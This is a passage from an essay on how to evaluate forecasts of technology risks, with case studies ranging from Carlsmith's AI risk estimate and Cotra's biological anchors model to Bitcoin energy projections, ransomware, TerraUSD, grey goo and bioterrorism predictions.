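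Small changes to the premises' probabilities greatly change the final estimate. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by the same amount gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. Raising both of the 40% figures to 56% would be enough, but he didn't say there which premises he had changed his mind about. This is unfortunate because the main advantage of splitting up an estimate is that other people can see where they disagree with it.

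Readers can replace any figure with their own, as Carlsmith encouraged them to do for the first premise. Someone who is sure that such systems will exist by 2070 gets about 8% instead of 5%. But changing one figure may mean changing others. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because researchers might have fifty years to work on the problem. If the systems arrive in 2030, researchers will have had much less time, and 40% may be too low.

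### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had earlier warned readers about futurists who pile up details, but he also thinks that people misuse the multiplication of probabilities. He named this misuse the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a 2016 post. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%.

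By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the later stages as they looked in 2015, without considering that a candidate who had passed the earlier ones would probably be stronger than he first appeared. Yudkowsky added that even people who know they should make this adjustment tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

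The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against Silver's method than the outcome is, although traders in the markets also knew how Trump had won the early stages, and Silver could not have.

Yudkowsky also complains that people forget alternative routes and avoid probabilities close to 100%. If an event has a 50% chance and requires six steps, the steps' probabilities must average about 0.89. Someone who finds 0.89 overconfident and writes 0.8 each time will get 0.26, about half the right answer. The error grows with the number of steps, so a sceptic can make an event look as unlikely as they like by adding more.

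Yudkowsky also criticized a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), points out that the probabilities were already conditional and that only one route to success was worth counting. For instance, he had thought simulating a frozen person's brain was fairly unlikely to prove too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps properly, and that an early version of his list included too many unspecified "other" failures.

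Kaufman's best evidence comes from business. Companies often estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, starting an order and paying for it, by multiplying the rates for each step. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. That is one person's recollection, but two disputed examples are also too few to show that the method usually fails.

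Kaufman is right about cases like the website, where a company can measure each rate among people who have completed the earlier steps. Those rates are already conditional, and the company has no reason to avoid a rate of 98% if it measures one. Yudkowsky's criticism applies more to one-off events, where every figure is a judgement and the steps share causes that the forecaster only partly understands. Most technology risk scenarios are one-off events. An assessor should still multiply the probabilities, because the formula is correct, but should use the result to check a direct estimate from base rates. If the two are far apart, the assessor can look for steps that aren't necessary, routes missing from the list, and later steps whose probabilities ignore the earlier ones.

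### Climate models with the wrong emissions

An author who states a scenario's conditions also makes it easier to judge later. Suppose that the 10% forecast for the drones rests on these figures:

0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

Suppose there is a 30% chance that shops will have large drone fleets by 2032. The chance of a mass fall of drones is 30% if those fleets exist and 1% if they don't, or about 10% overall. If few shops have bought drones by then, the 30% estimate for a mass fall was never tested, but readers couldn't tell that from a forecast that gave only the overall 10%.

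Climate projections are a real example, since each one combines a forecast of emissions with a model of how the climate responds. The link between them is forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance of energy entering and leaving the Earth. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected warming with the actual warming. Then they compared the warming for each unit of forcing, using this measure:

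Implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

| Test | Consistent | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 |
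| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 |

The most famous of these projections came from James Hansen and colleagues at NASA in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they thought was perhaps the most plausible of the three, projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the margin of uncertainty. Critics used the projection to attack climate physics, but the error came largely from its assumptions about future gases.

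Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so by this measure the projections did no better on the second. More of them may have passed the second test partly because past forcing is uncertain, which makes it harder to rule a projection out.

Some models also did worse on the second test. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-best score for temperature, 0.91, but the second-worst for warming per unit of forcing, 0.41. Like several others from the 1970s, it left out the time oceans take to warm, which made its climate too sensitive. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Someone who looked only at the temperatures would have trusted this model more than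 Hansen's, and would have been badly misled if emissions had taken a different course.

The first test matters more to a city planning a sea wall, because the city needs to know how warm it will get. The second test is more useful to a government choosing how much to emit, because it needs to know what effect each choice would have.

### The faulty number in Cotra's model

Explicit structure can also show which part of a failed forecast was wrong. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the "biological anchors" model, which estimated when AI would match human abilities in all areas. It started from several guesses about how much computing it would take to train such a system, most of them based on the human brain. It then used companies' spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same hardware) to estimate how fast the available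 computing would grow. The resulting dates centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the model using John Crox's comparison of its assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with data from Epoch AI. The assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close. But algorithmic progress was about 200% a year, while the model assumed about 30%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, the model underestimated the annual growth in effective computing, which was 10.7-fold rather than 3.6-fold. Algorithmic progress explains roughly three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

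To see why this mattered so much, suppose that AI needs G times as much effective computing as it has now, and that the amount grows g-fold each year. The wait is:

t = ln G / ln g

For a trillionfold gap, the wait is about 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. A tenfold mistake in G changes the wait by less than two years, even at the slower rate. The full model is more complicated, but this helps explain why its strangest assumptions had little effect on the forecast. Critics had mocked one anchor based on all the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. According to Alexander, dropping every anchor except the most plausible one hardly changes the forecast.

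Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was an easy one. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low.

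With the newer figures, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but that match doesn't show the date is right, and the 200% figure is itself an estimate. The evidence that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was too low is much stronger than the evidence for 2030.

The model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, where ranges would have shown more of the uncertainty. Yudkowsky had argued for earlier dates because either existing methods would succeed sooner than the model predicted or researchers would find new ones in the meantime. So far, faster progress with existing methods has been enough to make the 2050s look too late.

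Assessors can look for this kind of weakness before the outcome is known by changing each figure by as much as it could plausibly be wrong and seeing how much the answer changes. In the drone forecast, doubling the chance of a mass fall with small fleets, from 1% to 2%, adds less than one percentage point to the total. Doubling the chance of large fleets, from 30% to 60%, raises the total from about 10% to about 18%. The assessor's time is therefore better spent finding out how many drones shops are likely to buy.

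## Testing adoption assumptions against cryptocurrency scenarios

The drone forecast depends heavily on how many drones shops buy, and most technology scenarios include a similar guess about adoption. To check that guess, the assessor asks who must adopt the technology before the harm can occur, how many must do so, what each adopter gains, and who can refuse or block it.

The answers can differ within a single scenario. Large drone fleets will exist only if thousands of shops find drones cheaper than vans, and regulators, insurers and residents can all get in the way. One gang that wants cover for a robbery and gets hold of a jammer can bring down a fleet. An attack may therefore happen even if 99% of gangs have no interest in jamming, whereas the same lack of interest in drones among shops would mean there was no fleet to attack.

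Cryptocurrencies are a good case for trying the check because people have made confident predictions about them for decades. Some of these predictions required much of the population to take part, while others required only a few criminals.

Several of the predictions concern mining. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank to keep its accounts, so computers known as miners compete to add each new batch of transactions, or block, to a shared public record. To win, a miner has to solve a puzzle by making a huge number of guesses, which takes a lot of electricity. The reward is newly created bitcoins plus fees. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks so that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes, however many miners take part.

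### A projection based on dishwashers

In October 2018, Camilo Mora and colleagues at the University of Hawaii warned in *Nature Climate Change* that Bitcoin's emissions alone could push global warming past 2°C within three decades. The forecast was conditional on Bitcoin spreading as fast as other widely used technologies had. They didn't publish the formula behind their projections, but Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues reconstructed it in *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions* (2019) and got nearly the same results.

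Mora's team began by estimating Bitcoin's emissions in 2017. For each of the 55,864 blocks that miners solved that year, they picked a machine at random from a list of 62 models and worked out how much electricity it would have needed. They multiplied this by the emissions per unit of electricity where the winning miners seemed to operate. The total was 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 665 kg for each of the year's 104 million transactions.

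Next, they needed a number of future transactions. They took adoption records for 40 technologies, including dishwashers, electric power and credit cards, and lined them up from the first year of use. They then fitted a median curve, a fast one and a slow one, and applied the percentages to the 314 billion cashless payments that people make each year. The emissions for year j are therefore:

Cⱼ = 314.2 billion × fⱼ × 665 kg

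Here fⱼ is the share of cashless payments made in Bitcoin. The team added up each year's emissions until the total reached 231 billion tonnes of carbon (about 850 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), the low end of their range for what would take warming past 2°C.

Asking who could block this growth would have exposed a problem straight away. The 2017 estimate implied 114 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, or about 1,100 kilowatt-hours per transaction. At that rate, each curve would have needed the following amount in its first year:

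| Curve | First year | Transactions | Electricity needed | Year of passing 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2019 | 78 billion | 86,000 TWh | 2028 |
| Median | 2020 | 11 billion | 12,100 TWh | 2033 |
| Slow | 2023 | 8 billion | 8,800 TWh | 2039 |

According to Koomey's *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use*, the world used 21,200 TWh of electricity in 2016. The fast curve would have required four times that amount within about a year of the paper's publication, which no one could have supplied to the miners.

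### What the critics corrected

The most basic objection from Masanet and colleagues is that transactions don't drive mining. A block takes the same effort to mine whether it contains one transaction or thousands. If all the world's cashless payments moved to Bitcoin and blocks stayed at their average 2017 size, miners would have to produce about 18,000 blocks an hour, but the software allows only about six. At that rate, each block would have to hold about six million transactions, which would strain the network's communications but wouldn't necessarily require more mining. Mora's team had used the difficulty of the mining puzzles to estimate emissions for 2017, then switched to transactions for later years without explaining why.

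The adoption curves were also implausible. In the previous five years, the number of transactions had grown by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 a year. Three years at the highest rate would have multiplied it by 12, but the median curve required a 108-fold increase by 2020. In 2018, the number of transactions fell by 22%.

The 40 technologies were a poor reference class for a payment system. A dishwasher is useful to its owner even if nobody else has one, but Bitcoin is useful for shopping only if shops accept it. Most people who could pay with Bitcoin also already have a working card.

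The curves also contained mistakes. Mora's team often treated the first year in the data as the first year of use. For example, they started the curve for electric power in 1908, when 10% of American homes already had it, although Edison had begun selling it in 1882. Leaving out these slow early years made the curves too steep. The line labelled "credit card" seems to show debit cards, which reached about 80% of households in roughly the time that credit cards took to reach half of families. Computers, refrigerators and washing machines each appeared twice among the 40 technologies. Another entry was pollution controls for boilers, which spread quickly because regulators required them.

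Many of the 62 mining machines were so old that by 2017 they cost more to run than they earned. Removing those that couldn't cover running costs of five cents per kilowatt-hour cut the electricity estimate for 2017 from 114 to 28 TWh. With more recent data on power grids, the emissions estimate fell from 69 to 15.7 million tonnes. Mora's team had also assumed that the machines' efficiency and the grids' carbon emissions would stay the same for the next hundred years.

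Masanet and colleagues removed the unprofitable machines, let the grids become cleaner and corrected the adoption curves. With these changes, the model projected that warming would pass 2°C between 2075 and 2110. The result shows how much of the alarm came from inputs that a reader could have checked in 2018. It isn't a better forecast, because the model still ties emissions to transactions, and Masanet and colleagues say that their corrections can't fix the model.

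Adoption was the largest error. To see this, take the median projection for 2020 and put in the actual number of transactions from 2018, the last year that the critique covers:

| Inputs | Transactions | Emissions per transaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 billion | 665 kg | 7.3 billion tonnes |
| Actual adoption | 81 million | 665 kg | 54 million tonnes |
| Actual adoption and corrected 2017 emissions | 81 million | 151 kg | 12 million tonnes |

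Correcting the adoption assumption divides the projection by about 135, and correcting the 2017 emissions figure divides it by another four or so. Transactions recovered after 2018, but the network didn't process its billionth transaction until May 2024. Even at 665 kg each, a billion transactions would have emitted less than a thousandth of the 850 billion tonnes.

The claim that Bitcoin could push warming above 2°C depended on Bitcoin payments following the assumed adoption curve. They never did, so a strict scorer wouldn't count the claim as a miss. But the method of estimating emissions from payments can be judged separately, and it would have been wrong even if everyone had started paying in bitcoin.

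### Measured adoption in El Salvador

El Salvador is the closest thing to a test of whether people would use Bitcoin for everyday payments if a government pushed them to. In September 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. The law required businesses to accept it, and the government offered $30 in bitcoin to anyone who installed its payment app, Chivo.

Early in 2022, the economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households in El Salvador. More than half of adults had downloaded Chivo, the government's bitcoin app, which would look like very fast adoption on a chart of household technologies. But most of them stopped using it once they had spent the $30 sign-up bonus, and hardly anyone was still downloading it in 2022. About a fifth of businesses accepted bitcoin, and it made up about 5% of sales. In January 2025, after agreeing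 a loan with the International Monetary Fund, El Salvador made acceptance voluntary.

Salvadorans already used the US dollar, so most of them gained little by switching to bitcoin, whose price could fall 10% in a week. The law required shops to accept bitcoin, but most still refused. The resolution rule for a scenario about payments should count how many people keep paying with the technology after any subsidy ends, because downloads alone would have given the wrong answer in El Salvador.

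### All the world's electricity by 2020

A more dramatic claim about mining came earlier, in December 2017, when Jezard wrote *In 2020 Bitcoin will consume more power than the world does today* for the World Economic Forum. Jezard wrote that mining used 33 TWh a year and was reportedly growing by 25% a month, a rate at which it would match the electricity use of the United States in 2019 and could match that of the whole world by 2020. The arithmetic is right, since 33 TWh growing by 25% a month passes 21,200 TWh after 29 months, in the spring of 2020. A *Newsweek* headline went further and referred to all the world's energy, of which electricity is only a part.

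The 25% growth rate was doubtful even then. Koomey, who has studied how much electricity computers use for more than two decades and later co-wrote the critique of Mora's paper, compared two sets of estimates. Both showed roughly fourfold growth between late February 2017 and early January 2018, or about 14% a month. The 25% rate probably came from a short burst of growth while the price of bitcoin was soaring.

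The larger mistake was about what miners gain. The software creates a fixed number of bitcoins per block, so when miners use more electricity, they are competing harder for the same prize. In the long run they can't spend more on electricity than they earn, which sets a ceiling (ignoring fees):

Electricity used ≤ (bitcoins created × price of a bitcoin) / price of electricity

In 2017, miners received 12.5 bitcoins per block, or about 657,000 a year. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of the world's electricity would have cost them about $1.06 trillion. To pay for it, they would have needed a bitcoin price of about $1.6 million, but the highest price that December was just under $20,000. Anyone who believed that miners would use all the world's electricity within three years should also have expected bitcoin to become at least 80 times more valuable in that time.

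Mining was actually using electricity at a rate of about 96 TWh a year on 1 January 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact*, so the 2017 claim was more than 200 times too high. The measurement is itself uncertain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin electricity consumption* describes a major revision of the method, which lowered the estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh, as Unlock Blockchain reported. An error of that size does not change the verdict on the claim.

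The International Energy Agency's 2019 commentary *Bitcoin energy use* cites a precedent, a 1999 *Forbes* article predicting that the internet economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Related studies, which Koomey says the coal industry funded, put the internet's share of American electricity use in 2000 at 8%, but he and his colleagues found that it was 1%.

### What the energy warnings got right

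Both warnings were very wrong about size, but mining does use a lot of electricity, and its use has kept growing. The best recent figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which surveyed 49 mining firms that together had nearly half of the network's computing power. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports preliminary results from a second survey.

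| Estimate or projection | Electricity (TWh a year) | Emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mora's team, for 2017 | 114 | 69 |
| Masanet and colleagues' correction, for 2017 | 28 | 15.7 |
| IEA, for about 2018 | 45 | 10–20 |
| Mora's median projection, for 2020 | 12,100 | 7,300 |
| Jezard's claim, for 2020 | 21,200 | None given |
| Cambridge, June 2024 | 138 | 39.8 |
| Cambridge, December 2025 (preliminary) | 190 | 48 |

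Bitcoin's emissions in late 2025 were still below what Mora's team had attributed to 2017. At the late 2025 rate, Bitcoin would take well over 17,000 years to emit 850 billion tonnes. But its electricity use had grown almost sixfold since Jezard's article. Koomey had put Bitcoin's share of the world's electricity at about 0.1% in January 2018, and by June 2024 it was 0.54%. He had said Bitcoin's electricity use would soon matter more if it kept growing at anything like its recent pace, which he thought unlikely. Growth did slow a great deal, but Bitcoin's electricity use still came to matter more.

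American firms were more willing than firms elsewhere to answer Cambridge's first survey, so the mix of energy sources it reports may not be typical. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also warns that the emissions estimate on its website is probably about 43% too high, because its data on where miners operate date from January 2022.

Assuming fixed efficiency would have been a serious error even with perfect adoption figures. Mining's electricity use is the number of guesses per second multiplied by the energy each guess takes. Between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, the network's computing power grew more than fivefold, while the energy used fell from a little over 60 joules per trillion guesses to 23.7. Without that improvement, the network would have needed about 420 TWh a year at the end of 2024, compared with about 165.

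Bitcoin's electricity use depends on adoption by investors, because their demand sets the price of bitcoin and therefore how much miners can spend on electricity. The price rose from about $6,300 in October 2018 to $93,390 at the end of 2024, while the reward per block fell from 12.5 bitcoins to 3.125. Together, these changes suggest that miners' revenue grew about 3.7-fold. Electricity use grew about threefold from 2018 to mid-2024. Two points don't prove a relationship, but revenue would have been a far better guide than card payments. At the price and reward of late 2024, and at the $45 per megawatt-hour that the median miner paid, miners' revenue could have bought at most about 340 TWh a year. Because the reward halves roughly every four years, the price has to double in that time to keep this maximum from falling.

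Miners can also cause local problems even when they use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA pointed out in 2019 that they can move quickly to wherever power is cheap, strain the supply and provoke a backlash. Governments can block them, as China did in 2021, although many miners moved elsewhere. Koomey advised utilities to charge miners in advance for new power lines so that other customers wouldn't have to pay if the miners left.

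He also noted that a cryptocurrency could cut its energy use by orders of magnitude by changing its software. Ethereum, the second-largest, did this in 2022. Instead of solving puzzles, its participants now put up money that they lose if they cheat. Ethereum used to need about a third as much electricity as Bitcoin, but now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026). Bitcoin's latest figure is about 24,000 times higher. Bitcoin's users would have to agree to a similar change, and miners who have bought specialised machines have an obvious reason to refuse.

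### Extortion and black markets

Some older predictions about cryptography required far fewer people to change their behaviour. In 1996, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a computer virus could hold files to ransom. An earlier attempt, the AIDS Trojan of 1989, had failed because the key to undo the damage was hidden in the program, where experts could find it. Young and Yung avoided this with public-key cryptography, which lets anyone lock data with a public key that only the holder of the matching private key can unlock.

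In Young and Yung's design, the virus carries the attacker's public key. It generates a random key on the victim's computer, encrypts the files with it, then encrypts that key with the public key and deletes the unencrypted copy of the key. The victim has to send the encrypted key to the attacker, who decrypts it for a fee. Studying the virus doesn't help, because only the attacker has the private key. Young and Yung built a working version to show this was possible, and also suggested defences.

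This is how modern ransomware works. The adoption check would have given readers reason to take the warning seriously, since one capable criminal could carry out the attack and keep the money. Victims can refuse to pay, especially if they have backups, but the attacker needs only some to give in. Suppose a gang spends $100,000 attacking a thousand firms. If 1% pay $50,000 each, the gang makes $400,000 in profit.

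The warning gave no date, and ransomware didn't become a large business until after CryptoLocker appeared in 2013. This was probably partly because criminals lacked a good way to collect the money, since banks can reverse transfers and the police can trace them. CryptoLocker's victims could pay in bitcoin. So even this scenario depended partly on other people adopting cryptocurrency, because an ordinary firm needed exchanges where it could buy some at short notice, but the firm's customers and employees didn't have to use it. By 2023, victims were paying more than $1 billion a year, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

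Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, made much broader predictions in his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* of 1988. He expected cryptography to let people trade anonymously, and thought that within ten years computers would be fast enough to make this practical and almost unstoppable. The manifesto contains several claims that needed very different numbers of people:

| Claim | Who had to take part | Outcome |
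|---|---|---|
| People will trade illegal goods anonymously online | Some thousands of buyers and sellers | Silk Road opened in 2011, and others replaced it after the FBI closed it in 2013 |
| Anonymous markets will trade state secrets freely | A few people with access, plus buyers | Large leaks occurred, but mostly through publishers and without payment |
| States will lose much of their power to tax and to control trade | Most workers, employers and firms | Did not happen |

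Drug dealers and their customers had a strong reason to use an anonymous market, and a few thousand of them were enough to keep one going. When the police closed a site, they couldn't stop a new one from opening. Still, May's forecast was too early. A forecast made in 1988 for 1998 would pass under Mullins's 30% window only if the event came between 1995 and 2001, and Silk Road opened a decade after that window closed. May might have replied that he was predicting when the technology would be fast enough, and his forecast did better on that reading.

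For states to erode as the scenario predicted, nearly everyone would have had to hide their income. Most people's employers report their wages to the tax office, and a worker who wanted to be paid in secret would have to find an employer willing to break the law too. Shops, landlords and banks can also refuse untraceable money, and governments can regulate the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Taxes in rich countries now take a slightly larger share of national income than they did in 1988.

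### Assassination markets

These cases suggest that scenarios needing only a few strongly motivated users deserve more attention than those needing most of the population. A mid-1990s essay by the American engineer Jim Bell is a good test of this rule, because its scenario seems to need only a few such users but its prediction failed.

Bell proposed a website where people would anonymously pay into a pot attached to a named official. The pot would go to whoever correctly predicted the date of the official's death, and the killer would be best placed to do that. He calculated that if one American in a thousand gave a dollar, the pot would reach about $250,000. He expected the threat to make government impossible.

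The technology for assassination markets arrived, but there is no well-documented case of one paying for a killing. In 2013, someone opened a site called Assassination Market that took bitcoin. Its largest pot, about $75,000, was for Ben Bernanke, then head of the US Federal Reserve. When a prediction market called Augur opened in 2018, users soon created bets on whether famous people would die, but hardly anyone put money on them.

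The number of users was small compared with the population, but the motives were weaker than they look. A donor commits a serious crime for a tiny increase in the chance that the official dies, and can get the same result free if others pay. The killer has to trust an anonymous website, which might be a fraud or a police trap, to pay afterwards. A ransomware gang can avoid much of this because it controls the attack and can unlock one file to prove that it has the key. Black-market sellers do have to win the trust of strangers, but they can build a reputation through hundreds of small sales, which a hired killer can't easily do.

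An assessor should count the participants a scenario needs, and also ask whether each would gain enough to act alone and how far they must trust the others. The explanation behind this rule relies on hindsight, and another reader might give more weight to the fear of prison or to most people's unwillingness to pay for murder. With only a handful of cases, the rule can help decide which scenarios to examine first, but it can't supply a probability.

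### A currency that needed its users to stay

Falling adoption can also be a risk, when a system is safe only as long as people keep using it. Ryan Clements, a law professor at the University of Calgary, argued in *Built to Fail* (2021) that this is true of algorithmic stablecoins. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Most issuers hold dollars or similar assets to back their coins, but an algorithmic stablecoin relies mainly on incentives for traders to push the price back to its fixed value.

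The largest was TerraUSD. Its holders could always exchange one coin for a dollar's worth of a second cryptocurrency, Luna, which the system created on the spot. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of Luna and make two cents. Each exchange also removed a TerraUSD coin from circulation, which helped restore its price.

This works only while other people want to buy Luna. When Luna costs $80, paying out $1 billion takes 12.5 million new coins. Those coins push the price down, and at ten cents the next $1 billion takes 10 billion coins. Holders who see this have a strong reason to cash out before everyone else, which pushes the price down further.

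Clements argued that algorithmic stablecoins need a minimum level of demand, traders who keep stepping in and reliable price information, and that nobody can guarantee any of these in a crisis. He could also point to earlier failures, including Iron Finance, whose supporting token fell to almost nothing within a day in June 2021. In May 2022, about seven months after his article appeared, holders rushed to sell TerraUSD. The supply of its supporting token, Luna, rose from about 350 million coins to more than 6 trillion within days, and the two cryptocurrencies together lost roughly $40 billion in value.

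The article doesn't count as a forecast that TerraUSD would fail in 2022, because it gave no date or probability and was about the whole type of coin. It was still a very good warning, because it identified the mechanism and gave holders a reason to leave in time. The adoption check would have supported the same warning. Many people held TerraUSD because a linked savings scheme called Anchor paid nearly 20% interest, which the scheme couldn't afford for long. Because the coin's rapid growth depended on that interest, it only increased the number of people who would want to leave when the interest ended, though supporters saw the growth as evidence that the coin worked.

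A single successful warning could still be one lucky guess among many. Critics had predicted for years that Tether, the largest stablecoin, would collapse, but it survived the same crisis. Some of them doubted that Tether had the reserves it claimed, which outsiders couldn't easily check. Clements's argument, by contrast, was about a design that anyone could examine, and several coins with similar designs had already failed.

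## Working out why a predicted harm did not come

Suppose that by 2033 no drone fleet has fallen on a city. An assessor who just marks the forecast as a miss learns little about whether to trust the next such warning. Perhaps shops never bought large fleets, so nobody could have brought one down, and the author misjudged how far the technology would spread. Perhaps gangs could have brought down a fleet but found easier ways to cover a robbery, and the author misjudged their motives. Or perhaps operators read the warning and fitted a second navigation system, in which case the author may have been right.

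The assessor first looks for a working device or a realistic demonstration from before the scenario's deadline. Without one, the capability probably never arrived. If it did arrive, the assessor counts the people who tried to use it as feared and asks what advantage the capability gave them over easier methods. Concluding that someone prevented the harm takes more evidence. Someone must have acted in time, the action must have changed the cause of the harm, and there must be some sign of what would have happened otherwise. It is best to assess each claim separately, because parts of one scenario can fail for different reasons.

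### Nanomachines that nobody built

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Some could also build copies of themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first. Drexler warned that escaped machines able to feed on living matter could destroy the biosphere, a fear that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much wider audience in *Wired* in 2000. Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

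In a revised account published in 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, but said that nobody could build one with existing tools and that making one would take deliberate, difficult engineering. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained that machines that don't copy themselves can do the same manufacturing more simply and efficiently. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, the early focus on self-replication came from using biology as the model. So the scenario had assumed a design feature that engineers turned out not to need.

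This is a fairly clear case of a capability that never arrived. No one is reported to have built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, let alone one that copies itself. Even Mullins's 30% allowance for lateness would extend Joy's 20 years only to 2026.

Safeguards can't have prevented grey goo, because people couldn't have built assemblers anyway. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the proposed safeguards from Drexler's own book to guidelines that the Foresight Institute's members and others completed around 2000. Because people never had assemblers, the absence of grey goo is also no evidence that they would handle them responsibly. It counts against Joy's date, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the danger if people ever build the machines.

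### An attack by the end of 2013

In *World at Risk* (2008), the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress had set up, concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commission considered only biological and nuclear weapons, and thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one.

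The forecast set no minimum size for the attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski objected that the government estimate behind it could cover a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. The chairman, Bob Graham, noted that the 2001 anthrax letters had killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.

The verdict therefore depends on the threshold. No terrorist caused mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon by the deadline. But in April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters to President Obama and a senator containing ricin, a poison that American law treats as a biological weapon. The letters killed nobody. They might count as a hit on the loosest reading, though hardly anyone who read the forecast in 2008 would have had them in mind. Even on the strict reading, one miss is weak evidence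 against "more likely than not", which allows for an almost 50% chance that nothing happens.

The word "unless" also allowed the commission to say that no attack came because the world had acted. Its own follow-up makes that hard to believe, at least for biological weapons. In January 2010, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and wrote that the risk had "continued to grow". It was less critical on nuclear weapons, where it thought President Obama was making a serious effort. The commission's condition was far from met at that point, though nearly four years of the forecast period remained, and the campaign against al-Qaeda in that time may have prevented an attack.

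It is harder to say whether terrorists lacked the means or the desire. The same report card stated that biological weapons were well within al-Qaeda's "present capabilities", but its next sentence said that al-Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists, which suggests that it didn't yet have it. Earlier attempts suggest that the means were scarcer than the commission feared. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it killed nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The 2001 letters did kill people, but the FBI concluded that they came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Probably most people who wanted to carry out a deadly attack lacked the means, and hardly any of the small number of specialists who had the means wanted to use them.

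### A bet that nobody could settle

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet on a similar question, with a clearer threshold. Rees would win if a single event of bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident with the same effect) caused a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd. Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Pinker argued that people overestimate dangers they can easily imagine.

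Officially reported deaths from Covid-19 rose from about half a million at the end of June 2020 to about 1.8 million at the end of December, so the pandemic passed the threshold however "casualties" is defined. But Rees wins only if the virus came from a laboratory, while Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals without human error. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the virus's origin.

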